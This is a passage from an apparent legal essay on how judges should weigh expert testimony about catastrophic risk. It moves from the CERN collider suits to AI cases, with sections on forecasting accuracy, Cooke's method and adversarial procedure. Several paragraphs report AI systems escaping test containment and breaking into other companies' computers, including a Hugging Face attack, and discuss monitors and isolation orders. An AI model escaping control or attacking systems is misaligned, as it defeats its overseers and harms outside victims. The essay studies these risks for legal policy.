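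Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine how likely the experts were to be wrong. They would ask whether the underlying theory was new or still changing, whether the work depended on many assumptions and calculations, whether the experts' group discouraged dissent, and whether its members stood to gain from the answer. Judges can investigate these questions through documents and cross-examination.

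They had plenty to ask about in the collider's history. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, and in 2001 two teams showed that this one might. Wilczek, one of the three physicists who supported the government in Hawaii, had co-written a safety review of an earlier American collider. Under one set of assumptions, that review put the chance of destroying the Earth below 1 in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After another physicist criticised it, the team revised the figure to 1 in 50,000 and no longer gave a view on what risk was acceptable.

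*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) adds a further check, comparing experts' views on their own project with their views on other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall thought the collider's risk too small to worry about. But she had written about the financial crisis that experts have conflicts of interest and that even unlikely events deserve attention if they could do enough damage.

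This is a good way to decide how far to trust an assurance, but it can't measure the danger. Biased experts are sometimes right, and most large engineering projects have a close-knit staff, a tight schedule and a lot of money already spent. A judge who treated these as grounds for an injunction would stop many safe projects. Johnson set no threshold, took no position on whether the collider should run, and thought disaster very unlikely. The approach would be more useful as a reason to order an independent review, with one team assessing the risk neutrally and another trying to prove the project is dangerous. A judge should ask the claimants' experts the same questions, since some of them may have built careers on warnings.

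### When the expert's argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the same concern into mathematics. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the answer holds only if the argument behind it is sound. A court also has to allow for the possibility that it is flawed:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

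The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, the expert's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The first term of the sum is still about one in a billion. The second is one thousandth of one thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

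The chance of a flaw in an expert's argument may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a 1954 nuclear test that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers' model had left out an important reaction. One safety argument for the earlier American collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

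There is much less evidence about the size of the risk if the argument is flawed. In the table, the expert's figure stays at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Assumed risk if the argument is flawed | Overall probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

The alarming result in the first row comes almost entirely from Wagner's guess of 50%. Ord and colleagues concede that for the collider "we really have very little idea" what the figure should be. A mistake in an argument for safety is not by itself evidence of danger, so a lawyer who finds one in a developer's safety case still needs separate evidence of how dangerous the system is.

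The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, but there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall figure falls to about 46%. A moderate estimate can move up or down. With the same 50% chance of a flaw, an expert's 10% falls to about 5% if the risk in the flawed case is 0.1%, and rises to 15% if that risk is 20%.

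A second argument for safety helps if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is one in a million. In the original example, that would bring the overall risk back down to about two in a billion. The Giddings and Mangano paper took this approach. It argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would keep an electric charge, making them easier for stars to stop, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out the dangerous kinds. A judge should therefore prefer a reviewer who uses different methods and data to one who rechecks the developer's calculations, although experts with the same training may still share a mistake.

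### Expected loss

Richard Posner, a federal judge, recommended multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its cost, much as in the Learned Hand test. As Johnson recounts, Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) applied this method to the earlier American collider. He put the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion over ten years, its costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of disaster over that period at one in a million, and the cost of human extinction at $500 trillion in present value. By these estimates, the expected loss of $500 million exceeded the net benefit of $400 million, so running the experiment was $100 million worse than not running it. Posner meant this analysis for Congress or a regulator, but a judge could use the same calculation.

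Johnson objected that small changes to Posner's inputs reverse his result. Posner had valued a life at $50,000 and admitted to plucking the yearly benefit of $250 million "out of the air". Johnson used $35,000 and $350 million and got a net gain of $1.1 billion from the collider. He seems to have omitted Posner's doubling of the loss to cover future generations, but including it still leaves a gain of about $950 million. At $5 million a life, which is closer to what economists normally use, the expected loss is $30 billion even without counting future generations. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any risk above zero would rule out the experiment.

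Johnson was too pessimistic in concluding that cost-benefit analysis shed little light on the case. A judge who doesn't calculate the expected loss still has to decide, and trying several values shows which disagreements affect the result. In 1997 another judge in Hawaii used estimated costs and probabilities when refusing to stop the launch of the Cassini spacecraft, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. Engineers could base those probabilities partly on past rocket failures. Calculating expected loss helps most when both sides' probabilities lead to the same decision, because the judge then doesn't need to decide which expert is right. It helps least with extinction, because experts' estimates of its probability differ so widely.

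### Concrete and imminent injury

Federal courts avoid much of this difficulty by requiring standing. A claimant must show an injury that is concrete and actual or imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. In the CERN suit, the Ninth Circuit held that "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury. Even if that fear had counted as an injury, an American environmental impact statement would not have stopped CERN, which had not been properly served. The standing rule has the advantage that it let the judges decide a case about a claimed 50% chance of doomsday without ruling on particle physics.

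Some versions of the rule are hard to defend because they could leave no one able to challenge a danger that threatens everyone. According to Tan, an editor of a law and technology journal, the government argued that Sancho had no personal injury because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which represented the physicists on appeal, also argued that the injury was not particular to the claimants. But the Supreme Court accepted in Federal Election Commission v. Akins (1998) that a harm can be concrete even if many people share it.

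Imminence is the more serious obstacle. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, because expert calculations implied that the rule would give skin cancer to two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members. Three years later, in Summers v. Earth Island Institute, the Supreme Court refused to let another group rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member would be harmed. Mank's *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2011) discusses both cases, and Mank has argued elsewhere that courts should instead ask whether there is a "realistic threat" of harm. That test would suit irreversible dangers better, because a court may be unable to prevent such a harm once it is imminent. Wagner would probably still have lost, because he offered little evidence that the threat was realistic.

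Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, and a state attorney general can usually sue under a consumer-protection or nuisance statute without being personally injured. So standing is a much smaller obstacle in the main AI suits than it was for Wagner.

### Precaution

Sancho and Wagner also invoked the European precautionary principle, which favours caution when the evidence is uncertain. Gillmor rejected the argument because the principle is not part of American law. Johnson found an American equivalent in Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway (1946), in which a railway wanted to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only through an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at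 whatever odds".

Taken literally, that rule would close the railway as well as the mine. The danger was also far better established than the collider's, since the trial judge had found that the ground would possibly, even probably, slip. Under Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), federal courts now grant a preliminary injunction only if irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening is not likely in the ordinary sense, however many people it would kill. A state court that weighs the size of the harm against the strength of the case would have more freedom to act on such a risk.

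Regulators have more room for caution than judges. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, the Supreme Court's lead opinion allowed an agency to make cautious assumptions, but only after the agency had found a significant risk. Under that opinion, a one in a billion chance of death was clearly not significant, while one in a thousand might well be. But those were risks to one person, and a one in a billion chance of killing everyone on Earth is an expected loss of about eight lives.

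Delay can also do harm. A halt to AI training might postpone a medical advance that would have saved lives. Wagner asked to keep the collider off until he and others had reviewed CERN's next safety report, a review he said would take him at least six months. Johnson worried that judges who always chose caution would let frivolous objectors halt any project too complicated for a layperson to understand.

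A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can get almost anything banned by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends the principle that a huge potential harm lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously, replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. They are, but a high number may have no better support than a low one, as Wagner's 50% shows. Ord and colleagues give a better answer, which is that dropping a pencil could in theory destroy the world, but so could not dropping it, and with no plausible mechanism for either, the two risks cancel out. A court can likewise ask the claimant for evidence of a mechanism that makes the activity more dangerous than the alternative, much as the German court did.

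### Leaving the choice to legislatures

When Gillmor dismissed the Hawaii case, she quoted an earlier Supreme Court ruling that policy disagreements belong in the political process. There are good reasons for this view. Experts can help to estimate a risk of extinction, but they cannot settle how much of that risk people should accept in exchange for scientific knowledge or cheaper software. A legislature can hear from more than two sides, bind a whole industry and later revise its decisions. Congress had also made a political decision of a kind about the collider by providing more than $500 million for it.

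Johnson replied that if judges always decline, scientists become the only judges of their own experiments. This argument was strong against CERN, which had immunity in its host countries, but it is weaker against American AI developers, because Congress and the states can regulate them. But some legislatures have already given courts a role by passing broad statutes that let attorneys general seek injunctions against unfair practices and nuisances, and a judge who applies one is not taking over the legislature's job. Those statutes don't specify an acceptable chance of extinction, so a judge can most easily justify an order that prevents harms they plainly cover, such as break-ins to other companies' computers. Isolating test environments better to prevent such break-ins might also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

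### How the AI cases differ from the collider case

A judge in an AI case will face some of the same difficulties. Many of the best-informed experts work for the defendants, the worst outcome would be irreversible, and the last steps in the argument from a known event to extinction depend on theory.

The most important difference is that AI systems have already escaped control and done damage, whereas nobody had ever seen an accelerator make a black hole. The attack on Hugging Face had identifiable victims and a partly understood mechanism, which would answer much of the objection that defeated Wagner, at least where the feared harm is another break-in.

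A court can also use incidents to test a developer's argument for safety. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether an estimate for a large disaster also predicts the right number of smaller ones. Suppose a developer's safety case implies that one large experiment in 100,000 will lead to an escape. The chance of even one escape in 300 experiments would then be about 0.3%. If there have been three escapes, the argument is almost certainly flawed, and the court no longer needs retraction rates from medical journals to estimate the chance of a mistake. The developer may have fixed the fault since, but would then need evidence that the new system is safe.

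In one respect, the collider's defenders had better evidence than AI developers do. Cosmic rays had produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars, and there is no comparable natural record for advanced AI. The collider's danger also depended on fixed laws of physics, while each new AI model may be more capable than the last, so a good record with current models is weaker evidence about future ones.

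Particle physicists almost all said that the collider was safe, and CERN's chief scientist told a reporter that CERN officials were instructed to call the probability of disaster zero. AI specialists disagree openly, and some heads of AI companies have warned of catastrophe, so a judge can find qualified experts on both sides more easily than Gillmor could have. A judge also has more options than CERN's critics offered, such as ordering a developer to isolate its tests, monitor its agents or delay one model without shutting down altogether. Such an order is much less burdensome than a ban, so a court could justify it on a lower probability of catastrophe, and perhaps on the recorded break-ins alone.

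## How accurate are experts' judgements of AI risk?

Before ordering a developer to isolate its tests or delay a model, a judge needs an estimate of how likely another harmful incident is. Researchers have measured how accurate experts' estimates of this kind are, but they can do so only for events whose outcomes become known during the period they track.

### How to score a forecast

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen. A well-calibrated expert can still be unhelpful. If models escape in 1% of experiments, an expert who always answers "1%" is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a judge which experiments are dangerous.

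The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022, forecasters estimated when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had given it 2.3%. Their scores on this question are:

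Experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

Both groups did much worse than someone who answered 50%. But one miss doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. An event with a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 cases, so a useful score needs many questions.

Scoring experts' forecasts does little to show who is right about the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. If a year passes without one, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, both close to the perfect score of 0, although the first expert thinks the danger is a hundred times greater. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only slight evidence against the first expert, because the chance of that is 90% on the first estimate and 99.9% on the second. A court would need centuries of records to choose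 between the two, and AI systems won't stay the same for that long.

### Two early measurements

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers replied, 15% of those contacted. Together they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Grace and colleagues warned that the respondents were experts in AI, not forecasting, and that people who disagree so widely cannot all be close to the truth.

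One of the survey's forecasts already looks much too slow. The researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

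The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuading each other, though few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks: Evidence from a Long-Run Forecasting Tournament"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

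By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI models had scored higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across those three tests and the Olympiad, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. These four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent ones would be, because the same advances in language models probably raised all the results. The forecasters also overestimated some technological progress, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

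Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. A witness who makes a prediction about next year's models should therefore have to explain why it is better than one made by extending the past trend.

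The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risks. A witness's good record on short-range questions is therefore little reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk, whether high or low.

### Predicting test scores and predicting harm

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe an ongoing effort to collect forecasts that can be checked later. The panel, LEAP, began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier companies. The experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, answer new questions every month.

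Two LEAP surveys have already produced clear comparisons, and the Forecasting Research Institute has reported on both. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey from late 2025, which asked about a hard programming test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one from April and May 2026, which asked about the longest software task AI would complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

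Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 volunteers' forecasts with what happened that year. Two other studies cover biology. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked for predictions about an experiment in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus.

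| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard programming test in 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Best score on a professional cybersecurity test in 2025 | 421 volunteers | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on a very hard mathematics test in 2025 | 421 volunteers | 40% | 40.7% |
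| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies at the end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| When AI matches the top virologists on the written test | 46 biology and biosecurity experts | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Novices with AI who finish all three laboratory tasks | 17 virologists | 40% | 5.2% |
| The same | 30 superforecasters | 16% | 5.2% |

Most of the errors about test scores were underestimates of how fast AI would improve. The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because 33% was five correct answers out of 15. The volunteers did rather well on several tests, although they were mostly junior people who expected rapid progress.

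In the laboratory experiment, the forecasters made the opposite mistake. They expected AI to help novices a great deal, but about four people with AI (5.2%) finished the three tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) who had only the internet. With 153 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but if AI had helped as much as the virologists predicted, about 30 people in the AI group would have succeeded. The experiment also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

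The two biology studies suggest that experts can underestimate what a model knows while overestimating what a person can do with it. A lawyer who wants to show danger will cite the virology test, and the developer will cite the laboratory experiment. A judge should ask for a forecast of how far the model's knowledge would improve what a person can do in practice, since that is where the experts were most clearly wrong about harm.

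The experts' answers were not always consistent. In the first biology study, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. A model did so within months. But when Parry and colleagues later asked a different group about a similar outbreak, the median was again 0.3%. The later group may have had good reasons for its estimate, but the unchanged median makes it hard to rely on the earlier forecast that the risk would rise fivefold.

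### How far experts still disagree

LEAP's spring 2026 survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, expected it in 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Researchers have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The 2047 date was 24 years away when Grace and colleagues asked in 2023, as was LEAP's 2050 date in 2026. The definitions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but a predicted date that keeps moving later is poor support for testimony about when a danger will arrive.

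Others expect AGI much sooner. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would improve fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Epoch AI had earlier cited Erdil as someone who thought AGI was several decades away.

Opinions about danger differ at least as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The former OpenAI employee whom Florida cited in September put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, whereas LEAP's median for the less extreme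 catastrophe was 5% by 2050, even with rapid progress.

Experts and superforecasters agree more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public gave 35%. These forecasts are closer to what a court can use, because people will eventually be able to check them against what happened, and because past accidents and cyberattacks offer some guide.

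Medians hide much of the disagreement between experts. A quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Murphy and colleagues calculated that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. A party who wants a high or low estimate can therefore probably find a well-qualified witness to support it in any of these professions.

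### How wording and recruitment move the median

Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of their questions, so the results show how much the wording mattered. The answer was 2047 when they asked about machines doing every task, but 2116 when they asked about automating every occupation, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Some researchers named the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability, and their midpoint was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for a given year, and their midpoint was 34 years away.

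The median answers to the extinction questions were logically inconsistent. The median was 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", but 10% when the question specified that people had been unable to control the AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. A lawyer cross-examining a witness who relies on either figure should ask about the other.

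The format in which people give their estimates can matter even more. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people saw examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are probably harder to sway, but Grace and colleagues thought they might show a smaller effect.

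Recruitment can also bias the results. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting. Many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. A reader of the tournament's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The volunteers who made forecasts for 2025 came mainly through a newsletter and social media posts by AI Digest, which publishes material about AI progress. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* puts their median date for human-level AI at 2030. That is about two decades before LEAP's.

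Whether a forecast counts as right can depend on the detailed rules for resolving the question. LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize counts a problem as solved only when the institute that awards the prize accepts the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030. His 2% will get an excellent Brier score even though AI did the mathematics in 2026. Anyone who quoted it in court as a forecast of AI's ability would badly mislead the judge.

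### Cooke's method

Surveys usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a form of expert elicitation that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. These questions provide a way to check the experts. There normally isn't one, because people turn to experts when data are missing, as Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*.

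The organisers write the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and a set of calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts answer each question with a range. In *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, a study of an invasive fish, the experts gave a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert asked how many of 200 attacks a monitoring system would catch might answer 90, 140 and 180, meaning a 5% chance of fewer than 90, an even chance of fewer than 140 and a 5% chance of more than 180.

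The organisers then score calibration. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest. If s is the share of true answers that fell in each range, p is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and N is the number of questions, they calculate:

D = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges

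The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, found by looking up D in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The score falls steeply as overconfidence increases. An expert with three answers below the range, three above, and the other 14 split evenly scores about 0.10. One with six below, six above, and the other eight split evenly scores about one in 700,000.

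The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The organisers multiply the two scores and usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. If one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for informativeness, and another scores 0.1 and 2, their products are 0.5 and 0.2, so the first gets 71% of the weight and the second 29%. The organisers then use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the target questions.

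Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of Cooke's method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, so we should not assume that a distinguished witness is well calibrated. Cooke's weighted combinations of the experts' judgements were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. A later check set the weights using some questions and tested them on others, and they outperformed equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. However, Lin and Cheng reanalysed 40 older studies in 2009 and found no significant difference, so the evidence that Cooke's weights improve on a simple average is weaker than the evidence that many experts are overconfident.

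A version for AI would need calibration questions that resemble the disputed risk. Experts might predict how often an unreleased model will escape from a specified test environment, what share of planted attacks a monitor will catch, or how many novices will complete a task with a model's help. The developer would have to supply the results, and no participant could know them in advance. Each generation of models would need new questions, since someone who understood last year's models well may misjudge the next. LEAP already collects ranges for many questions that will soon have answers, so its organisers have much of the data they would need.

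Even a careful test of experts' forecasts could not validate a probability of extinction. An expert who forecast escape rates accurately would deserve more weight on other escape rates, and perhaps on the damage that an escaped model does in its first week. Extinction is much further removed from what was tested, and the results of the 2022 tournament give no reason to expect that accuracy would extend to it.

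### Who is an expert on AI risk?

A claim that AI will cause a disaster usually draws on several subjects. For a witness to be right that a new model will help an amateur start an epidemic, the model must be capable enough in biology, its safeguards must fail, the amateur must succeed in the laboratory, and the pathogen must spread before anyone can contain it.

Machine-learning researchers can explain how developers train a model and why its abilities may grow, but they have no special knowledge of viruses or public health. Safety evaluators can test whether safeguards fail, though most of their evidence is about existing models. Biologists know how hard the laboratory work is, and security specialists know how hard it is to break into a defended network. Both can still misjudge how much AI helps, as the virologists did. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters did better than either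 group of specialists, although the samples were small and the differences were not statistically significant.

Forecasters are skilled at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, but they depend on other people for the technical facts. The superforecasters' poor results on AI progress in 2022 show that general forecasting skill isn't enough either. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting test. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, disputes this. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the test had reliably beaten the market prices they were given. Most of the questions answered so far are short-range, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out, so even a clear win for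 AI would be weak evidence that it can forecast catastrophe.

Errors can multiply when one witness covers the whole chain. If the estimate for each of the four steps is double the correct value, the final probability is 16 times too high, and halving each estimate makes it too low by the same factor. A judge can reasonably ask witnesses which steps they have studied themselves, and require either another expert or published evidence for the rest.

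### Which claims have an error rate?

Judges applying Daubert look for an error rate, and whether a claim about AI has one depends much more on the type of claim than on the witness's reputation.

| Claim | What is known about its accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often a named model misbehaves in a stated test | Others can rerun the test and calculate the sampling error |
| How well AI will score on a specific test within about a year | Several scored forecasts; large misses are common, and most were too low |
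| How much AI will help people to cause harm | Very few scored forecasts; in the laboratory experiment, the median was about five times too high |
| When AI will match people at nearly all work | No final outcome to score; wording alone can move the median by decades |
| Whether AI will cause a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Not yet scored, but somebody will be able to |
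| The probability of human extinction from AI | No known error rate, and no practical way to obtain one |

Even in the second row, an error rate applies only to a group of forecasters and a type of question. An individual witness would need a personal record of all their forecasts, written down in advance, including the bad ones. Few experts on AI risk could produce one today. They could start by forecasting the next model's escape rate, if developers agreed to publish the result, however embarrassing.

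## Does hearing opposing experts lead to the right answer?

Few experts on AI risk have a record of checked forecasts, so a court relies mostly on the other side to find mistakes in their evidence. The argument for letting each side call its own experts is that an opponent has a strong reason to look for those mistakes. A claimant may lose the case by overlooking a bad assumption in a developer's safety test, whereas a neutral adviser has no such stake in finding it.

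### What the economic models show

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties reveals all the relevant information. They assumed the information is verifiable, which in the simplest case means a party can hide a fact but can't fake one.

Suppose a developer has run 100 containment tests and can either show the judge the logs or say nothing. If no model escaped, it will show them. A judge who realises this will take silence to mean at least one escape, so a developer with exactly one escape will also show its logs, to avoid being suspected of more. The same reasoning applies to two escapes, then three, until only a developer with the worst possible record has no reason to show its logs. The judge can therefore learn the results without hearing from a second party, provided the judge knows that the tests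 took place and that the developer wants to look safe.

A less suspicious judge can still get the right answer if the parties' interests are so opposed that every fact helps one of them, because that party will produce it. But the parties in AI cases don't always have such opposed interests. Musk and OpenAI were both building frontier AI, so neither gained much by showing the jury weaknesses their models shared.

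Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared a judge who hears two parties (the adversarial procedure) with one who investigates alone (the inquisitorial procedure). The adversarial procedure was better even when the judge was, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage came from the burden of proof, because a judge can learn something from a party's silence but nothing from the judge's own failed search for evidence.

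In a simplified example, an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The developer has a 90% chance of having proof of which it is, and the claimant has a 30% chance. A judge who investigates alone has a 60% chance, the average of the parties' chances. Each party shows its proof only if it helps its own case.

- The judge who investigates alone finds the answer 60% of the time and guesses correctly in half of the other cases, so 80% of the decisions are right.
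- If the judge hears the parties and rules against the developer when neither proves anything, 95% are right. The only mistakes are the one in ten safe systems whose developer has no proof.
- If the judge rules against the claimant when neither proves anything, only 65% are right, because the claimant can expose just three in ten dangerous systems.

Hearing both sides is therefore better than a solo investigation when the better-informed side has the burden of proof, and worse when the other side has it. (If each party had a 60% chance of holding proof, all three methods would be right 80% of the time.) In most lawsuits over AI, the burden is on the claimant, who usually knows less. A judge can partly correct for this by inferring that evidence a developer failed to produce was unfavourable to it. Federal judges can draw that inference about lost electronic records only if they first find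 that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can make sense to pay two people to argue opposite causes instead of paying one person to investigate both. Suppose an investigator is rewarded only for moving the judge from a neutral starting position. Evidence of weak isolation would move the judge towards an injunction, and evidence of good monitoring would move the judge away from one. An investigator who has found the weak isolation has a reason not to look for the good monitoring, because finding both would return the judge to neutral. Two advocates, each rewarded for one cause, will both keep looking.

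This model describes lawyers and their clients better than it describes experts. American ethics rules generally forbid paying experts according to the result. Stuart Russell, for example, charged Musk by the hour. An hourly fee removes the neutral investigator's reason to stop early, but gives little reason to work especially hard.

### When one side owns the model

Each model depends on assumptions that a suit against an AI developer only partly meets.

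| Model | Main result | What it assumes | Fit with a suit against a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Opposed parties bring out the relevant facts | Parties can hide facts but not fake them, and each fact is available to the side it helps | Good for logs and repeatable tests that both sides have; poor for forecasts |
| Shin | Two parties can do better than a judge investigating alone | The judge knows which side is likelier to hold evidence and can count silence against it | The judge can guess that the developer holds it, but the claimant usually has the burden of proof |
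| Dewatripont and Tirole | Two advocates search more thoroughly than one investigator | Rewards depend on the decision, and each advocate can search | The claimant can search only the records it can get |

Unequal access to test results does the most damage. If a developer ran ten safety tests and publishes the four that went well, the claimant's expert can criticise those four but can't produce the other six. A judge who doesn't know the other six exist can't infer anything from the developer's silence about them, so the reasoning that forced the developer to show its logs doesn't apply. A list of every evaluation the developer ran on the model would let the judge ask about the missing ones, and would therefore help more than another expert's opinion of the published results.

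Forecasts can't be verified the way a log can, so an expert can exaggerate a probability without saying anything provably false. The models give no reason to expect that a judge who hears two experts disagree about such a probability will arrive at the right one.

### One expert against one

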